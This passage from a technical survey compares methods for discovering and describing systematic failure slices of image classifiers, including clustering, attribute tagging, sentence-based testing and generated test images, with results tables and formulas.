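| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

CB-SLICE does best in nearly every comparison, and on cats and dogs it matches GEORGE in precision. But these results don't show that concepts are responsible, because CB-SLICE groups only the misclassified images, while Domino groups all of them. On the bird data, the reported accuracies imply about 115 errors among 3,696 validation images. About 44% of those errors belong to one of the two known slices, compared with 5% of all the images, so images from these slices are about eight times as common in the set CB-SLICE starts from.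 Konforti and colleagues themselves think that grouping only the errors probably explains the advantage.

They also gave Domino only four groups for the bird data, a number they chose using a standard measure of how well separated clusters are. The groups averaged 924 images and the two slices had only 199 images combined, so a group that was mostly waterbirds on land would have been hard to produce. Domino's designers fit 25 groups and discard most of them. Running Domino's procedure on the errors alone, with a similar number of groups, would better show what the concepts add.

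The main drawback of CB-SLICE is that it needs a model built on labelled concepts. In the bird data, every image needed labels for 112 bird attributes and four kinds of background. CB-SLICE can't correctly name a failure that depends on something missing from the list, such as motion blur. The cat and dog data had no concept labels, so Konforti and colleagues used CLIP to assign them. This reintroduces the outside model at an earlier stage, and the method is again limited by what that model fails to detect.

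Concept models can also be worse at the original task, particularly on the slices in question. The ordinary network classified 75.0% of the waterbirds on land correctly, while the two concept models classified 47.7% and 63.6% correctly. For dogs indoors, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 48.0% and 42.0%. Part of the loss may come from deliberately passing concepts on as yes-or-no values. This reduces leakage, a problem in which probabilities carry information unrelated to the concept's name. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that models restricted in this way started with much lower accuracy than the paper's own low-leakage design and improved more slowly when users corrected a few concepts.

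For someone still choosing what kind of model to build, these drawbacks may be acceptable in exchange for errors that can be traced to named concepts. The decision is harder for someone whose ordinary classifier is already in use, because a new concept model trained on the same data would probably share some of its faults, especially those that come from the data, but would also have others of its own. Researchers have found ways to add a concept layer to an existing network, which would keep the diagnosis closer to the original model, but Konforti and colleagues did not test CB-SLICE on a network modified this way.

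## Labelling images with attributes and counting errors

Domino and similar methods group images first and look for names afterwards, so some groups get names that don't fit. Tag-then-slice methods work in the opposite order. For the bird classifier, a vision-language model would tag every test photograph with attributes such as "background: forest" and "light: dim", and a program would then look for tags and combinations of tags where the classifier's accuracy is low.

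Every slice found this way is defined by its tags, so it has a readable name. "Waterbird, background: forest" contains exactly the images with those tags. Clusters may not have such a name, since images that share attributes can lie far apart in CLIP's embedding space. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs of celebrity portraits that shared at least five labelled attributes, and 34% of the time such a pair was further apart than two portraits picked at random.

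This method misses faults that depend on an attribute nobody proposed. Suppose the classifier fails on birds photographed from below, but the list has no entry for camera angle. The errors will be scattered over many slices, and no slice may look unusually bad. Clustering could find this group of images, even if it named the group poorly.

The source of the list therefore matters a lot. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start from the conditions that safety experts specify for a system, such as the age and clothing colour of pedestrians. Such a list is easy to justify to a regulator, but they acknowledge that their method can't find weaknesses outside it. Other methods get the list from a language model or from the data.

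### HiBug and the lipstick classifier

Chen, Li and Xu (2023) automated the whole procedure in *HiBug*. In their main example, they trained a network to judge whether the person in a portrait is wearing lipstick, using data they had biased so that the network would rely on gender.

The user first asks ChatGPT for attributes, in this case ones that describe human appearance. ChatGPT returns hair colour, skin tone, age and gender, among others, and yes-or-no attributes such as having a beard or wearing makeup. BLIP, a vision-language model, then answers questions about a varied sample of the photographs, such as what colour the person's hair is, and its answers supply the possible values. Finally, BLIP assigns every photograph one value per attribute, which produces a table with one row per photograph.

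The program then finds slices by counting. Each photograph has exactly one full combination of values, so the program only has to go through the table once. A run with 4,536 combinations and 20,000 images took about a second. One slice consisted of young white men with brown hair, a pensive expression, no beard and no makeup. The network's accuracy on it was 60%, compared with about 91% overall.

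HiBug also sorts bugs by cause. It labels a slice a rare case if the error rate is high and few training images match the description. It reports a spurious correlation if the network's predictions coincide with an attribute at a rate above a threshold. For the lipstick network, it listed sad and pensive expressions as rare cases and linked "female" to the prediction "lipstick", the planted bias.

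The second rule is useful because slice accuracy can miss this kind of bug. A network that relies on gender to predict lipstick does well on women who wear it and badly on women who don't, and averaging over all women can hide those errors. But predictions can also correlate with an attribute because the true labels do. If 80% of the women in the photographs wore lipstick, a perfect classifier would predict lipstick for 80% of them and exceed a threshold of 0.7. Confirming a bug therefore still requires checking whether the network makes more mistakes on women without lipstick and on men with it.

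### HiBug's results

Chen and colleagues tested HiBug on the models with planted faults that Domino's designers had published. Of the 880 models with a planted correlation, they used only the 457 in which the correlation was above HiBug's threshold of 0.7. HiBug identified the exact feature, or a dictionary synonym, for 72.6% of them. It found the right attribute for 84.9%, including cases where its output was "female" and the planted feature was "male". Raising the threshold to 0.8 left 352 models, and the figures fell to 64.2% and 77.8%.

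The evaluation on rare cases used 99 of 118 models, leaving out those where the rare case was not really a kind of the labelled object, such as "menu" for "food". HiBug gave the right name or a synonym for 66.6% of the 99, and for 80.8% if more specific names, such as "latte" for "coffee", also count. Some of the misses may be excusable, because *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* reports that the model did better on several of this benchmark's planted slices than it did overall.

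These figures look far better than Domino's, but the comparison is indirect. Domino's designers scored finding and naming slices separately, so Chen and colleagues suggest multiplying the two results. For correlations, a precision of 50% and a naming accuracy of 41% would give about 20%. But a precision of 50% doesn't mean that Domino found half of the slices, and the names may well be more accurate for the better groups. Domino's figures also include models with weak correlations. In addition, Domino chose from thousands of phrases, while HiBug used a list of attributes of human appearance on a benchmark whose planted correlations involve celebrity faces.

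Chen and colleagues also checked whether the network did worse on new images from the same slices. They took the lipstick slices with a validation accuracy at least 20 points below the network's, and collected new photographs with the same tags. Accuracy on these was 0.804, against 0.907 for new photographs in general. The weakness was real but only about half as large as it had seemed, as would be expected after picking the worst of many slices, since some look bad by chance. For a network that recognises retail products, the gap did not shrink, with an accuracy of 0.539 against 0.778.

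This check can't show that the names are right, because the new photographs were selected using the same kind of automatic tags. If BLIP tends to tag dim photographs as "pensive", the new "pensive" photographs will be dim too.

### Keeping descriptions short

HiBug's description of the young men gives a value for every attribute, and most of these values are probably unrelated to the errors. PRIME keeps a tag only if it affects the error rate.

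PRIME doesn't need a list of attributes. An existing tagger, the Recognize Anything Model, assigns whatever words from its vocabulary fit an image. Rezaei and colleagues then look at one class at a time, because water in the background helps a classifier with waterbirds and hurts it with landbirds. After they drop uncommon tags, about 100 remain per class, and a program tries every combination of up to four. A set of tags S counts as a failure mode for class c if it meets three conditions:

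number of images with all the tags in S ≥ s

A(S) ≤ A(c) − a

A(S without t) ≥ A(S) + bₙ, for every tag t in S

Here A is the classifier's accuracy, s is a minimum number of images, a is the required drop, and bₙ is a margin that depends on the number of tags n. The last condition keeps the description minimal by requiring that the set of images be noticeably easier when any tag is removed. Rezaei and colleagues generally require a margin of 10 percentage points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four.

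One of their classifiers got 86.2% of apes right overall, but only 41.9% of those tagged "hang", "branch" and "black". On new images, its accuracy was 41.2% with all three tags, 54.7% to 56.3% with any two, and 69.2% to 73.2% with just one. Dropping any one of the three tags raises accuracy by at least 13 points, so all three belong in the description.

On 88,400 animal photographs in 17 classes, the search took less than five minutes and found 132 failure modes when the required drop was 30 points. On new images, 86% of these failure modes still had a drop of at least 25 points. The descriptions fitted their images better than Domino's did, although a vision-language model judged the fit rather than people.

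Minimal descriptions can still repeat one another. For Waterbirds, PRIME returned 21 descriptions, including "wood" and "stem" for waterbirds and "crow, water" and "black, sea" for landbirds. Most of these describe birds on the wrong background, but PRIME doesn't merge them.

A list of tags also doesn't show which object each tag describes. In one failure mode, accuracy was 35% on fox images tagged "zoo" and "white", compared with 82% on all fox images. The white thing could be the fox or something behind it, but a language model turning the tags into a sentence might write "a white fox in a zoo". Rezaei and colleagues therefore use a language model to turn tags into sentences only when generating test images.

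### Better attributes and a faster search

HiBug's attributes mostly describe the main object, and their values can be inconsistent. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) ran HiBug on photographs of people in various poses and found that its values for "age" included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar images could end up in different slices.

HiBug2 prompts a multimodal model for attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as its sharpness. To find attributes that suit the dataset, it prompts the model to describe how pairs of images differ. It also prompts for features that might make two classes hard to tell apart. It fixes the list of values before tagging the whole dataset, and gives the tagger "not visible" as an option.

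The wider range of attributes can reveal failures that few people would think to look for. In a test of BLIP on five kinds of bear, the model tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears in photographs that contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

HiBug2's slices can specify just a few attributes, which makes the descriptions shorter but the search harder. With 20 attributes, each image belongs to 1,140 different slices of three attributes. The search starts with single tags and adds one at a time. Adding a tag can raise or lower accuracy, but it never increases the number of matching images, so the program can discard any combination with fewer than ten images, along with every longer combination that contains it. For slices of four attributes, this search was 510 times faster than checking every combination against every image.

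HiBug2 finally removes any slice with higher accuracy than a shorter description that it extends. This requirement is weaker than PRIME's margin, because even a tiny drop in accuracy is enough to keep a tag, and the lists are long. On the bear images, HiBug2 found 1,086 three-attribute slices on which a ResNet18's accuracy was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy. It found 499 such slices for CLIP and 384 for BLIP.

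Many of these slices probably reflect the same few faults. Chen and colleagues retrained the ResNet18 on 20 photographs of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 87.5% on such photographs and from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared a tag with them, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on slices with no shared tag.

HiBug2 also predicts error slices that the validation images may not reveal, for example by replacing a tag in a known error slice with a similar one. Average performance on the slices predicted this way was 64.6% lower than overall for a detector of cars and pedestrians, but only 7.6% lower for the bear classifier.

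In the paper's only direct comparison of HiBug2 and HiBug on the bears, each method selected 500 extra training images. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9% with HiBug2's images, 83.2% with HiBug's and 81.7% with random ones. The difference between the two methods is small here but much larger in a harder test on object detection.

### Failures that depend on regions and relations

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises, so one street scene can contain twenty correct boxes and one missed bicycle. Methods that score whole images don't identify which object caused the error. Tags also don't specify how objects relate to each other. "Bicycle", "person" and "occluded" could describe a bicycle behind a person or a person behind a bicycle, and the detector may fail on only one of them.

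GH-ESD replaces tags with hypotheses in ordinary language, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Some come from a language model that lists likely difficulties for the task. For others, a vision-language model describes regions in the actual images, and a language model turns recurring features into hypotheses. A vision-language model then looks at each object or error region, with its position marked, and answers yes or no to whether the hypothesis fits. The score is

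c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two answers. A confident yes gives a value near 1.

GH-ESD then tests whether errors become more common as the hypothesis fits better. It sorts the regions with scores above 0.5, moves a window along them, and fits a line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. A steep slope in one window only shows that errors rise somewhere along the range, and it can occur by chance when the window is short. *GH-ESD* reports nearly the same overall result with a stricter test based on rank correlation, which is reassuring.

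The Apple researchers who developed GH-ESD also built a benchmark called GESD. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on more than 12,000 photographs. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors and defined 21 slices for each of the two tasks, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to slices. The table covers object detection and gives the average share of each method's top-ranked results that belong to the right slice.

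| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with GH-ESD's language model | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| HiBug | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Facts (clustering) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The advantage over HiBug2 is almost zero for the top five results but grows further down the ranking. The researchers had to adapt HiBug and Facts, which were designed for whole images, so these methods' low scores are less informative. The researchers also replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer, so the benchmark has no errors outside those slices to mislead a method, as there would be in practice.

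GH-ESD's gain in readability may matter more than its gain in precision, because nobody can work through the 3,666 tag combinations that HiBug2 produced. Of those combinations, 36% matched a defined slice, and together they covered 71% of the slices. GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, with 74% matching and 90% coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches and had also helped to write GH-ESD's hypotheses, which could have biased the percentages in GH-ESD's favour. The difference in the number of descriptions doesn't depend on those judgements.

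For simpler failures, this added complexity may not help. On Waterbirds, *GH-ESD* reports a perfect score on the top ten images for both GH-ESD and Domino. Even when hypotheses are written as sentences, the list will miss any failure that neither the language model nor the sampled images suggest.

### How wrong tags hide and create slices

All these methods depend on labels that another model assigned. Chen and colleagues argue in *HiBug2* that wrong labels are unlikely to matter much, since a few misplaced images hardly change a slice's average. This is true if the wrong labels are few and unrelated to the errors of the model being debugged, but sometimes neither condition holds.

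Gannamaneni and colleagues tested a network that should have recognised a person in each of 202,599 celebrity portraits. It was right 94.4% of the time, but it often classified people in hats as "artifact". CLIP tagged 7,393 of the portraits as showing women in hats, and the network's error rate on them was 38%. The dataset's own labels identified only 2,947 such portraits, and the error rate on those was 69%. At least 60% of the portraits CLIP tagged therefore didn't show women in hats, and these easier images made the failure look less serious than it was.

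Wrong tags can also put a false description at the top of the list. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ranked slices by CLIP's tags, "wearing hat, pale skin" came first. CLIP is bad at recognising pale skin, so the "pale skin" tag was probably noise and the real problem was with hats.

The risk is greatest when the same thing causes errors in both the tagger and the classifier. For example, the lipstick network might get 30% of dim photographs wrong and 5% of the rest, regardless of expression. If the tagger labels half the dim photographs "pensive" and almost none of the others, the "pensive" slice will have an error rate of nearly 30%. An engineer might then collect more pensive faces, even though the dim light is causing the errors.

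Vision-language models make systematic errors of this sort. Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026), in *Symbal*, give the example of a model that writes reports on chest X-rays and wrongly reports an enlarged heart when the image shows a pacemaker. The two often occur together, so the mistake looks plausible and is easy to overlook. Their method, Symbal, groups similar statements from a model's captions, finds the group that fits its images worst, and looks for a visual feature that those images share. It identified the planted error in 63.8% of 420 test datasets, nearly four times as many as the next-best method. The same approach could help check tags, though it would miss many errors.

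Even random errors add up when a description has several tags. Rezaei and colleagues checked PRIME's tagger by hand on 100 butterfly photographs. They found that 87% of the tags it assigned were correct (precision) and that it assigned 82% of the correct tags (recall). They consider this accurate, and it is for single tags, but if errors are independent, only about 66% of the images in a three-tag slice have all three attributes, and the slice contains only about 55% of the images that should be in it.

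### Auditing a sample of tags

Checking a small sample by hand shows which tags are reliable. Gannamaneni and colleagues draw 60 random images with a given tag, and a person counts how many are tagged correctly. If 51 are, the estimated precision is 84%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

They did this for tags on pedestrians in two collections of street scenes and one of railway scenes. The tag "female" was correct 84% to 97% of the time, but "young" was correct only 42% to 69% of the time. In Cityscapes, one of the street collections, "dark skin" was correct 55% of the time, and skin colour appeared repeatedly in the slices where the model they tested performed poorly. Claiming that a driving system overlooks dark-skinned pedestrians is serious, so someone should check the photographs behind the claim first.

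Estimating recall requires a second sample, from images without the tag. Suppose a tagger marks 500 of 10,000 images as "hat" and 90% of these tags are correct, so 450 of the tagged images show hats. If 3% of the other 9,500 images also show hats, the tagger has missed 285, and its recall is 61%. A sample of 60 untagged images would contain about two of the missed images, so the estimate is rough for rare attributes.

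Precision figures can also be used to correct a slice's error rate:

true error rate = (q₀e₁ − (1 − q₁)e₀) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here e₁ and e₀ are the classifier's error rates on images with and without the tag, q₁ is the share of tagged images that have the attribute, and q₀ is the share of untagged images that lack it. If e₁ is 38%, e₀ is 5%, q₁ is 60% and q₀ is 95%, the corrected rate is 62%. When the denominator is close to zero, the attribute is about as common among untagged images as among tagged ones, so the data support no conclusion about it. Gannamaneni and colleagues used this test to discard the pale-skin slice.

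The formula assumes that among images with the attribute, the classifier makes mistakes equally often on those tagged correctly and incorrectly, and that the same holds among images without it. Poor light could easily break this assumption, and the correction is rough. For women in hats, it gave an error rate of 61%, much closer to the true 69% than the uncorrected 38%. For people in hats without beards, the true error rate was 51%, but the uncorrected figure was 18 points too low and the corrected one 18 points too high. Gannamaneni and colleagues think overestimating errors is safer than underestimating them.

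When people will use a slice to decide what data to collect or what to tell a regulator, it is better to check the images directly. They can draw a random sample from the slice, remove the images with wrong tags, and recompute the error rate on the rest. This still leaves out images that should have had the tag, which may also be the ones the classifier most often gets wrong.

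## Testing conditions for which there are no labelled images

Clustering and tagging both start from labelled photographs, so they can't find a failure that the photographs don't contain. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, tested how much this affects Domino on Waterbirds. They removed validation images of birds on the unusual background, then checked how many of the top ten test images for Domino's slices showed such birds. With the original validation set, where half the birds are on the unusual background, all ten did. The figure was 95% when these birds made up a tenth of the set and 75% when there were none, compared with 50% for random picks.

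Someone who wants to test a condition that the dataset lacks can describe it in words, look for photographs of it elsewhere, or generate images of it.

### Sentences in place of images

Zhang and colleagues developed DrML, a method for testing classifiers that take CLIP's image vectors as input. In place of an image vector, a tester can give the classifier the vector for a sentence such as "a photo of a gull in the bamboo forest" and record the prediction. For Waterbirds, the researchers combined 200 species with four places to get 800 descriptions, and phrased each one in 80 ways. The species determines the correct label, so nobody has to label the descriptions. The tester's only work is to list the attributes, but they must be able to put vectors directly into the classifier.

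It isn't obvious that a classifier trained only on image vectors should work on sentence vectors, since a nearly constant gap separates the two. The explanation depends on the direction of this modality gap, g = x − y, where x is an image's vector and y is its caption's vector. Averaged by class, the gaps have a mean cosine similarity of 0.94 with the overall mean gap. The gap is also roughly perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from one another, with a mean cosine of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

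If both properties held exactly, every image vector would be the sum of a part v that varies between images and a fixed multiple of the gap, x = v + τg. A linear classifier multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights W, which gives Wv + τWg. The second term is the same for every image, so it can't help to separate gulls from pigeons. Zhang and colleagues prove that training removes it, for a squared-error loss with a penalty λ on large weights. When v and the target labels t both average zero, the quantity to minimise is

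E‖Wv − t‖² + τ²‖Wg‖² + λ‖W‖²

where E is the average over the training images. The first term doesn't depend on Wg, and the other two are smallest when Wg is zero, so the trained classifier has Wg = 0. Its output for an image is then Wx = W(y + g) = Wy, the same as its output for the caption.

In practice, the gap between image and caption vectors varies, so the match is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise 80 kinds of object in photographs. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68 on photographs and 0.54 on their captions. Subtracting the mean image vector from all images and the mean sentence vector from all captions raised the caption score to 0.62. Before this correction, the predictions for a photograph and its caption agreed 96% of the time, but even an untrained classifier's predictions agreed 86% of the time.

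DrML also estimates how much each attribute influences the prediction. The effect of the word "ocean" may depend on what else is in the sentence, so Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a kind of average from game theory:

s(a) = Σ_F [ |F|! (|A| − |F| − 1)! / |A|! ] · ( p(F ∪ {a}) − p(F) )

Here A is the set of all attributes, F runs over every subset of A that leaves out a, and p(F) is the average probability of "waterbird" for sentences with the attributes in F. With these weights, s(a) is the average change in probability from adding a, over all possible orders of adding the attributes to a sentence.

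Suppose there are only two attributes, "gull" and "ocean", and the classifier gives these made-up probabilities of "waterbird":

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| "a photo of a bird" | 0.30 |
| "a photo of a bird on the ocean" | 0.65 |
| "a photo of a gull" | 0.70 |
| "a photo of a gull on the ocean" | 0.95 |

Both weights are ½, so the influence of "ocean" is ½ × (0.65 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.30. For the real classifier it was 0.31, so mentioning the ocean raised the probability of "waterbird" by about 31 percentage points on average. "Bamboo forest" lowered it by 19 points and "broadleaf forest" by 15. The place should have no effect, so these figures reveal the planted correlation. "Lake" had an influence of only 7 points, although lakes were one of the two water backgrounds in the training data. The classifier may rely less on lakes, or CLIP's vector for the word may match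 the pictures poorly, and testing with sentences alone can't determine which.

Zhang and colleagues had images of every slice, so they could compare the accuracy DrML predicted from sentences with the actual accuracy on those images. The table's results for shapes come from the classifier they trained only on orange triangles and green squares.

| Slice | Predicted from sentences | Measured on images |
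|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Landbirds on land | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Green triangles | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Orange squares | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Pink triangles | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Red triangles | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The predictions for birds are close. For the shapes, DrML correctly picked out green triangles and orange squares as failures. It also picked out pink triangles, but the classifier got 99% of those pictures right. Zhang and colleagues still count them among the correctly identified failures because the training data had no pink shapes. The two real failures have the lowest predictions, so the ranking is still useful, but a tester without pictures wouldn't know that 0.30 meant a failure and 0.50 didn't.

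Across all combinations of attributes, the correlation between performance on sentences and on images was 0.68 for birds, 0.72 for faces and 0.79 for shapes. Testing with 20 pictures per slice from Stable Diffusion, a leading image generator at the time, gave lower correlations of 0.59, 0.54 and 0.53. The wording of the sentences strongly affected the correlation, which for faces rose from 0.18 to 0.70 when Zhang and colleagues turned bare lists of attributes into fluent phrases. A tester with no images cannot measure which wording works best. Some conditions, such as an unusual texture or orientation, are also hard to put into words.

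### Reading other classifiers through CLIP

Most classifiers don't take CLIP vectors as input, so Jiang and colleagues train an adapter, a small network that turns CLIP's vector for an image into the activations that the classifier computes for the same image. Training the adapter needs only unlabelled images. To test a sentence, they pass its CLIP vector through the adapter and then the classifier's last layer, so they need access to the classifier's internals. To get the attributes, a language model writes descriptions of typical images and a program extracts keywords from them.

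For a network trained on Waterbirds, this method found the planted problems with water and forest. It also listed "sky" as a problem for landbirds, perhaps because sky looks like water. For a classifier of hair colour, it linked errors on blond people to "man" and "beard", but also to "blue" and "grin", which could be new faults or noise. In the test with missing validation images, its score stayed at 95% because the method doesn't use those images.

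The adapter is an imperfect copy of the classifier. Jiang and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy on each group of images with the adapter's accuracy on sentences for that group. On Waterbirds, the average difference was 5 percentage points with the best adapter and 40 with a linear one. On celebrity faces, it ranged from 4 to 22 points among the non-linear adapters. On a third dataset, of animals, plants and vehicles in various settings, it was at least 17 points. The adapter that worked best on faces was off by 11 points on Waterbirds. Choosing an adapter by this measure requires labelled images of every group, which the tester doesn't have.

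Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, map in the opposite direction, from a network's activations to CLIP's vectors. For an image with activations z, they compute Mz + d, choosing the matrix M and vector d to bring the result as close as possible to CLIP's vector for that image. This linear map accounted for 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. It probably works better than Jiang and colleagues' linear adapter because this network had trained on a wide range of photographs, with only its last layer adjusted to the task, so its activations still held a lot of general information.

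The map lets Hu and colleagues check whether the network's activations for a truck are closer to "metallic" than to "ears". They do this for every pair of 18 concepts and show the results for a set of images as a grid, which they call a semantic heatmap. Each cell stands for a pair of concepts, not for part of an image as in a saliency map.

The map can also help locate a fault inside the network. Hu and colleagues took 145 images that the network had misclassified and CLIP had not, and checked whether CLIP could still recognise the class from the mapped activations. For 84 images it could, which suggests that the network's last layer was at fault. For the other 61 it couldn't, so they attributed those errors to the earlier layers. They tested this reasoning by planting bugs. When they scrambled some weights throughout the earlier layers, the method attributed 4,271 errors to those layers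 and 405 to the last layer. When they scrambled the last layer, it attributed 101 errors to the earlier layers and 4,571 to the last. But when they damaged only one block of the earlier layers, it wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the last layer.

Mapping into CLIP's space has the same limit as LADDER's translation, and mapping out of it can't reproduce activations that depend on details CLIP ignores. Either mapping could therefore lose a fault that involves fine texture. The semantic heatmaps also need images with class labels, so they can describe known errors but can't reveal a failure on a condition that nobody has photographed.

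### Searching the web with a person in the loop

Photographs of a rare condition often exist somewhere, even if the test set has none. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that searches for them in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web. AdaVision needs only the model's outputs, so it works even on commercial services that provide nothing else. A person must still judge the results.

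The person starts with a topic, such as "stop sign". AdaVision uses CLIP to retrieve matching images and runs the model on them. The person then marks some of the results as pass, fail or off-topic. For the next round, AdaVision blends the vectors of up to three on-topic images, preferably failures, and searches for images near a random point between this blend and the topic's vector. The new images therefore tend to resemble earlier failures while still fitting the topic. A small classifier, which AdaVision retrains after every round, moves likely failures to the top of the results. If the person notices that the missed signs are covered in snow, they can change the topic to "stop sign in snow". A language model, GPT-3, suggests other topics.

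In a user study, 40 people with training in machine learning tested an image classifier, Google's commercial object detector or a captioning model. Each had one round of 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and another with a plain search by topic. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve found at least two distinct bugs with it, compared with only one person using the plain search. They found, for example, that the classifier used kitchen worktops as evidence of a microwave, and that Google's detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

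Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino in a separate experiment. They took 30 topics from AdaVision sessions, some of them run by one of the researchers, and 30 descriptions from each of two versions of Domino. For each topic or description, they retrieved new images and labelled the first 50 that matched it. A large classifier failed on 28% of the images for AdaVision's topics and 7% to 9% of those for Domino's descriptions. ResNet-50, a smaller classifier, failed on 57% of the images for AdaVision's topics and 20% to 25% of those for Domino's descriptions, although the AdaVision topics came from testing the larger model. These averages exclude Domino's unusable descriptions, such as "a photo of setup by banana", which made up 62% of one version's descriptions and 33% of the other's.

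AdaVision's groups thus had two to four times the failure rate of Domino's. But Domino had no human help and only a fixed set of validation images, on which the larger classifier made few mistakes. The difference is better explained by AdaVision's access to billions of extra images and about twenty minutes of a person's time than by a weakness in clustering. The failure rates also don't measure how often a topic comes up in use. For example, how often a driving system meets snow-covered stop signs depends on where it is used.

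The method works best for everyday scenes. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may not suit specialised fields such as medical or satellite imaging, and that CLIP's searches get worse when a topic involves more relations between objects.

### Generating the missing images

An image generator can produce images of conditions that are too rare to find, and no person has to judge each result. The tester again needs only the model's outputs. One approach is to edit real photographs, so that each new image can be compared with its original. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates this for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A captioning model describes a photograph, and a language model changes one aspect of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or another object in the scene. Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to fit the new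 caption. A filter rejects captions that would change the correct label.

Prabhu and colleagues applied this to 15 classes for which models often rely on context. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 74.0% for a ResNet-50, and by 4 to 8 percentage points for three other models. In one surprising failure, the ResNet-50 no longer recognised a dog sled when the huskies pulling it were changed to schnauzers, presumably because few schnauzers pull sleds in the training data.

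The other approach is to generate images from scratch. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) filled in a template with a viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, and used Stable Diffusion to generate 16 images from each resulting prompt. For minivans, they tested 1,230 of the 18,720 possible combinations, chosen so that every possible set of three values, such as "rear view, orange, snowy", appeared at least once.

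The search found that images matching "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest" made some classifiers predict a snowplow. This makes sense because snowplows are often orange and work in snow, and a view from behind hides the plow. Changing only one of these attributes didn't mislead one classifier, but the full combination misled it in 300 of 1,000 images. A method that changes one attribute at a time, such as *LANCE*, would probably have missed this.

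In *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, Chegini and Feizi (2023) use generated images mainly to repair the model. They get a list of uncommon backgrounds for each class from ChatGPT, then use CLIP to match each misclassified photograph to one of them. This method starts from labelled failures, so it can't find a condition that is missing from the labelled images. CLIP must also assign an uncommon background even to a photograph with an ordinary one.

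### Telling a model's failure from the generator's

If a classifier doesn't recognise a minivan in a generated image, the image may not show a minivan. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can report a false failure when most of the images for a prompt show the wrong thing, and that only an independent judge, such as a person, can reliably catch this. In their tests, the method found planted bugs much more reliably with version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion than with two later versions, which followed the prompts less closely.

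The generator may also damage the image in ways that people don't notice. Prabhu and colleagues checked for this by passing the original photographs through the generator without editing them. The accuracy of the four models changed by at most 0.4 points, so regeneration alone didn't cause the drops. *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images, reports a similar check in which a classifier's outputs hardly changed.

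But this control doesn't account for mistakes in the edit itself. Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited images from *LANCE* and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% no longer show the labelled object, even a perfect classifier would lose about five points, which is close to the drops that Prabhu and colleagues report. The sample is small, so the true figure could be lower or higher. The edits also made unintended changes. Turning a "woman" into a "lifeguard" altered the person's apparent gender and made them muscular, so if a classifier failed on that image, we couldn't tell which change was responsible.

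Recent work with newer image editors still checks every edit. *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses the editor Flux Kontext, which doesn't always follow its instructions. For each edit, a language model writes about five yes-or-no questions, some about what should have changed and some about what should have stayed the same. For a gull moved to a forest, these might include "Is the bird a gull?" and "Are there trees behind it?" A vision-language model answers the questions, and *SafetyPairs* rejects the image if any answer is wrong. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. It marks the region that the edit should affect, then compares the images before and after, requiring enough change inside the region and little outside it. Either check can fail, because the model that answers the questions or finds the region could make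 the same mistake as the classifier.

Another test is whether a network can learn to tell generated images from real ones. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) trained one on 2,500 images of each kind per task, holding some back for testing, and it did little better than chance. This is reassuring, but the classifier being debugged could still react to traces of generation that this network missed. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) avoids the problem by altering images according to the classifier's explanations instead of using a generator. This shows more directly what would change the classifier's output, but the altered images may not resemble anything a scanner would produce.

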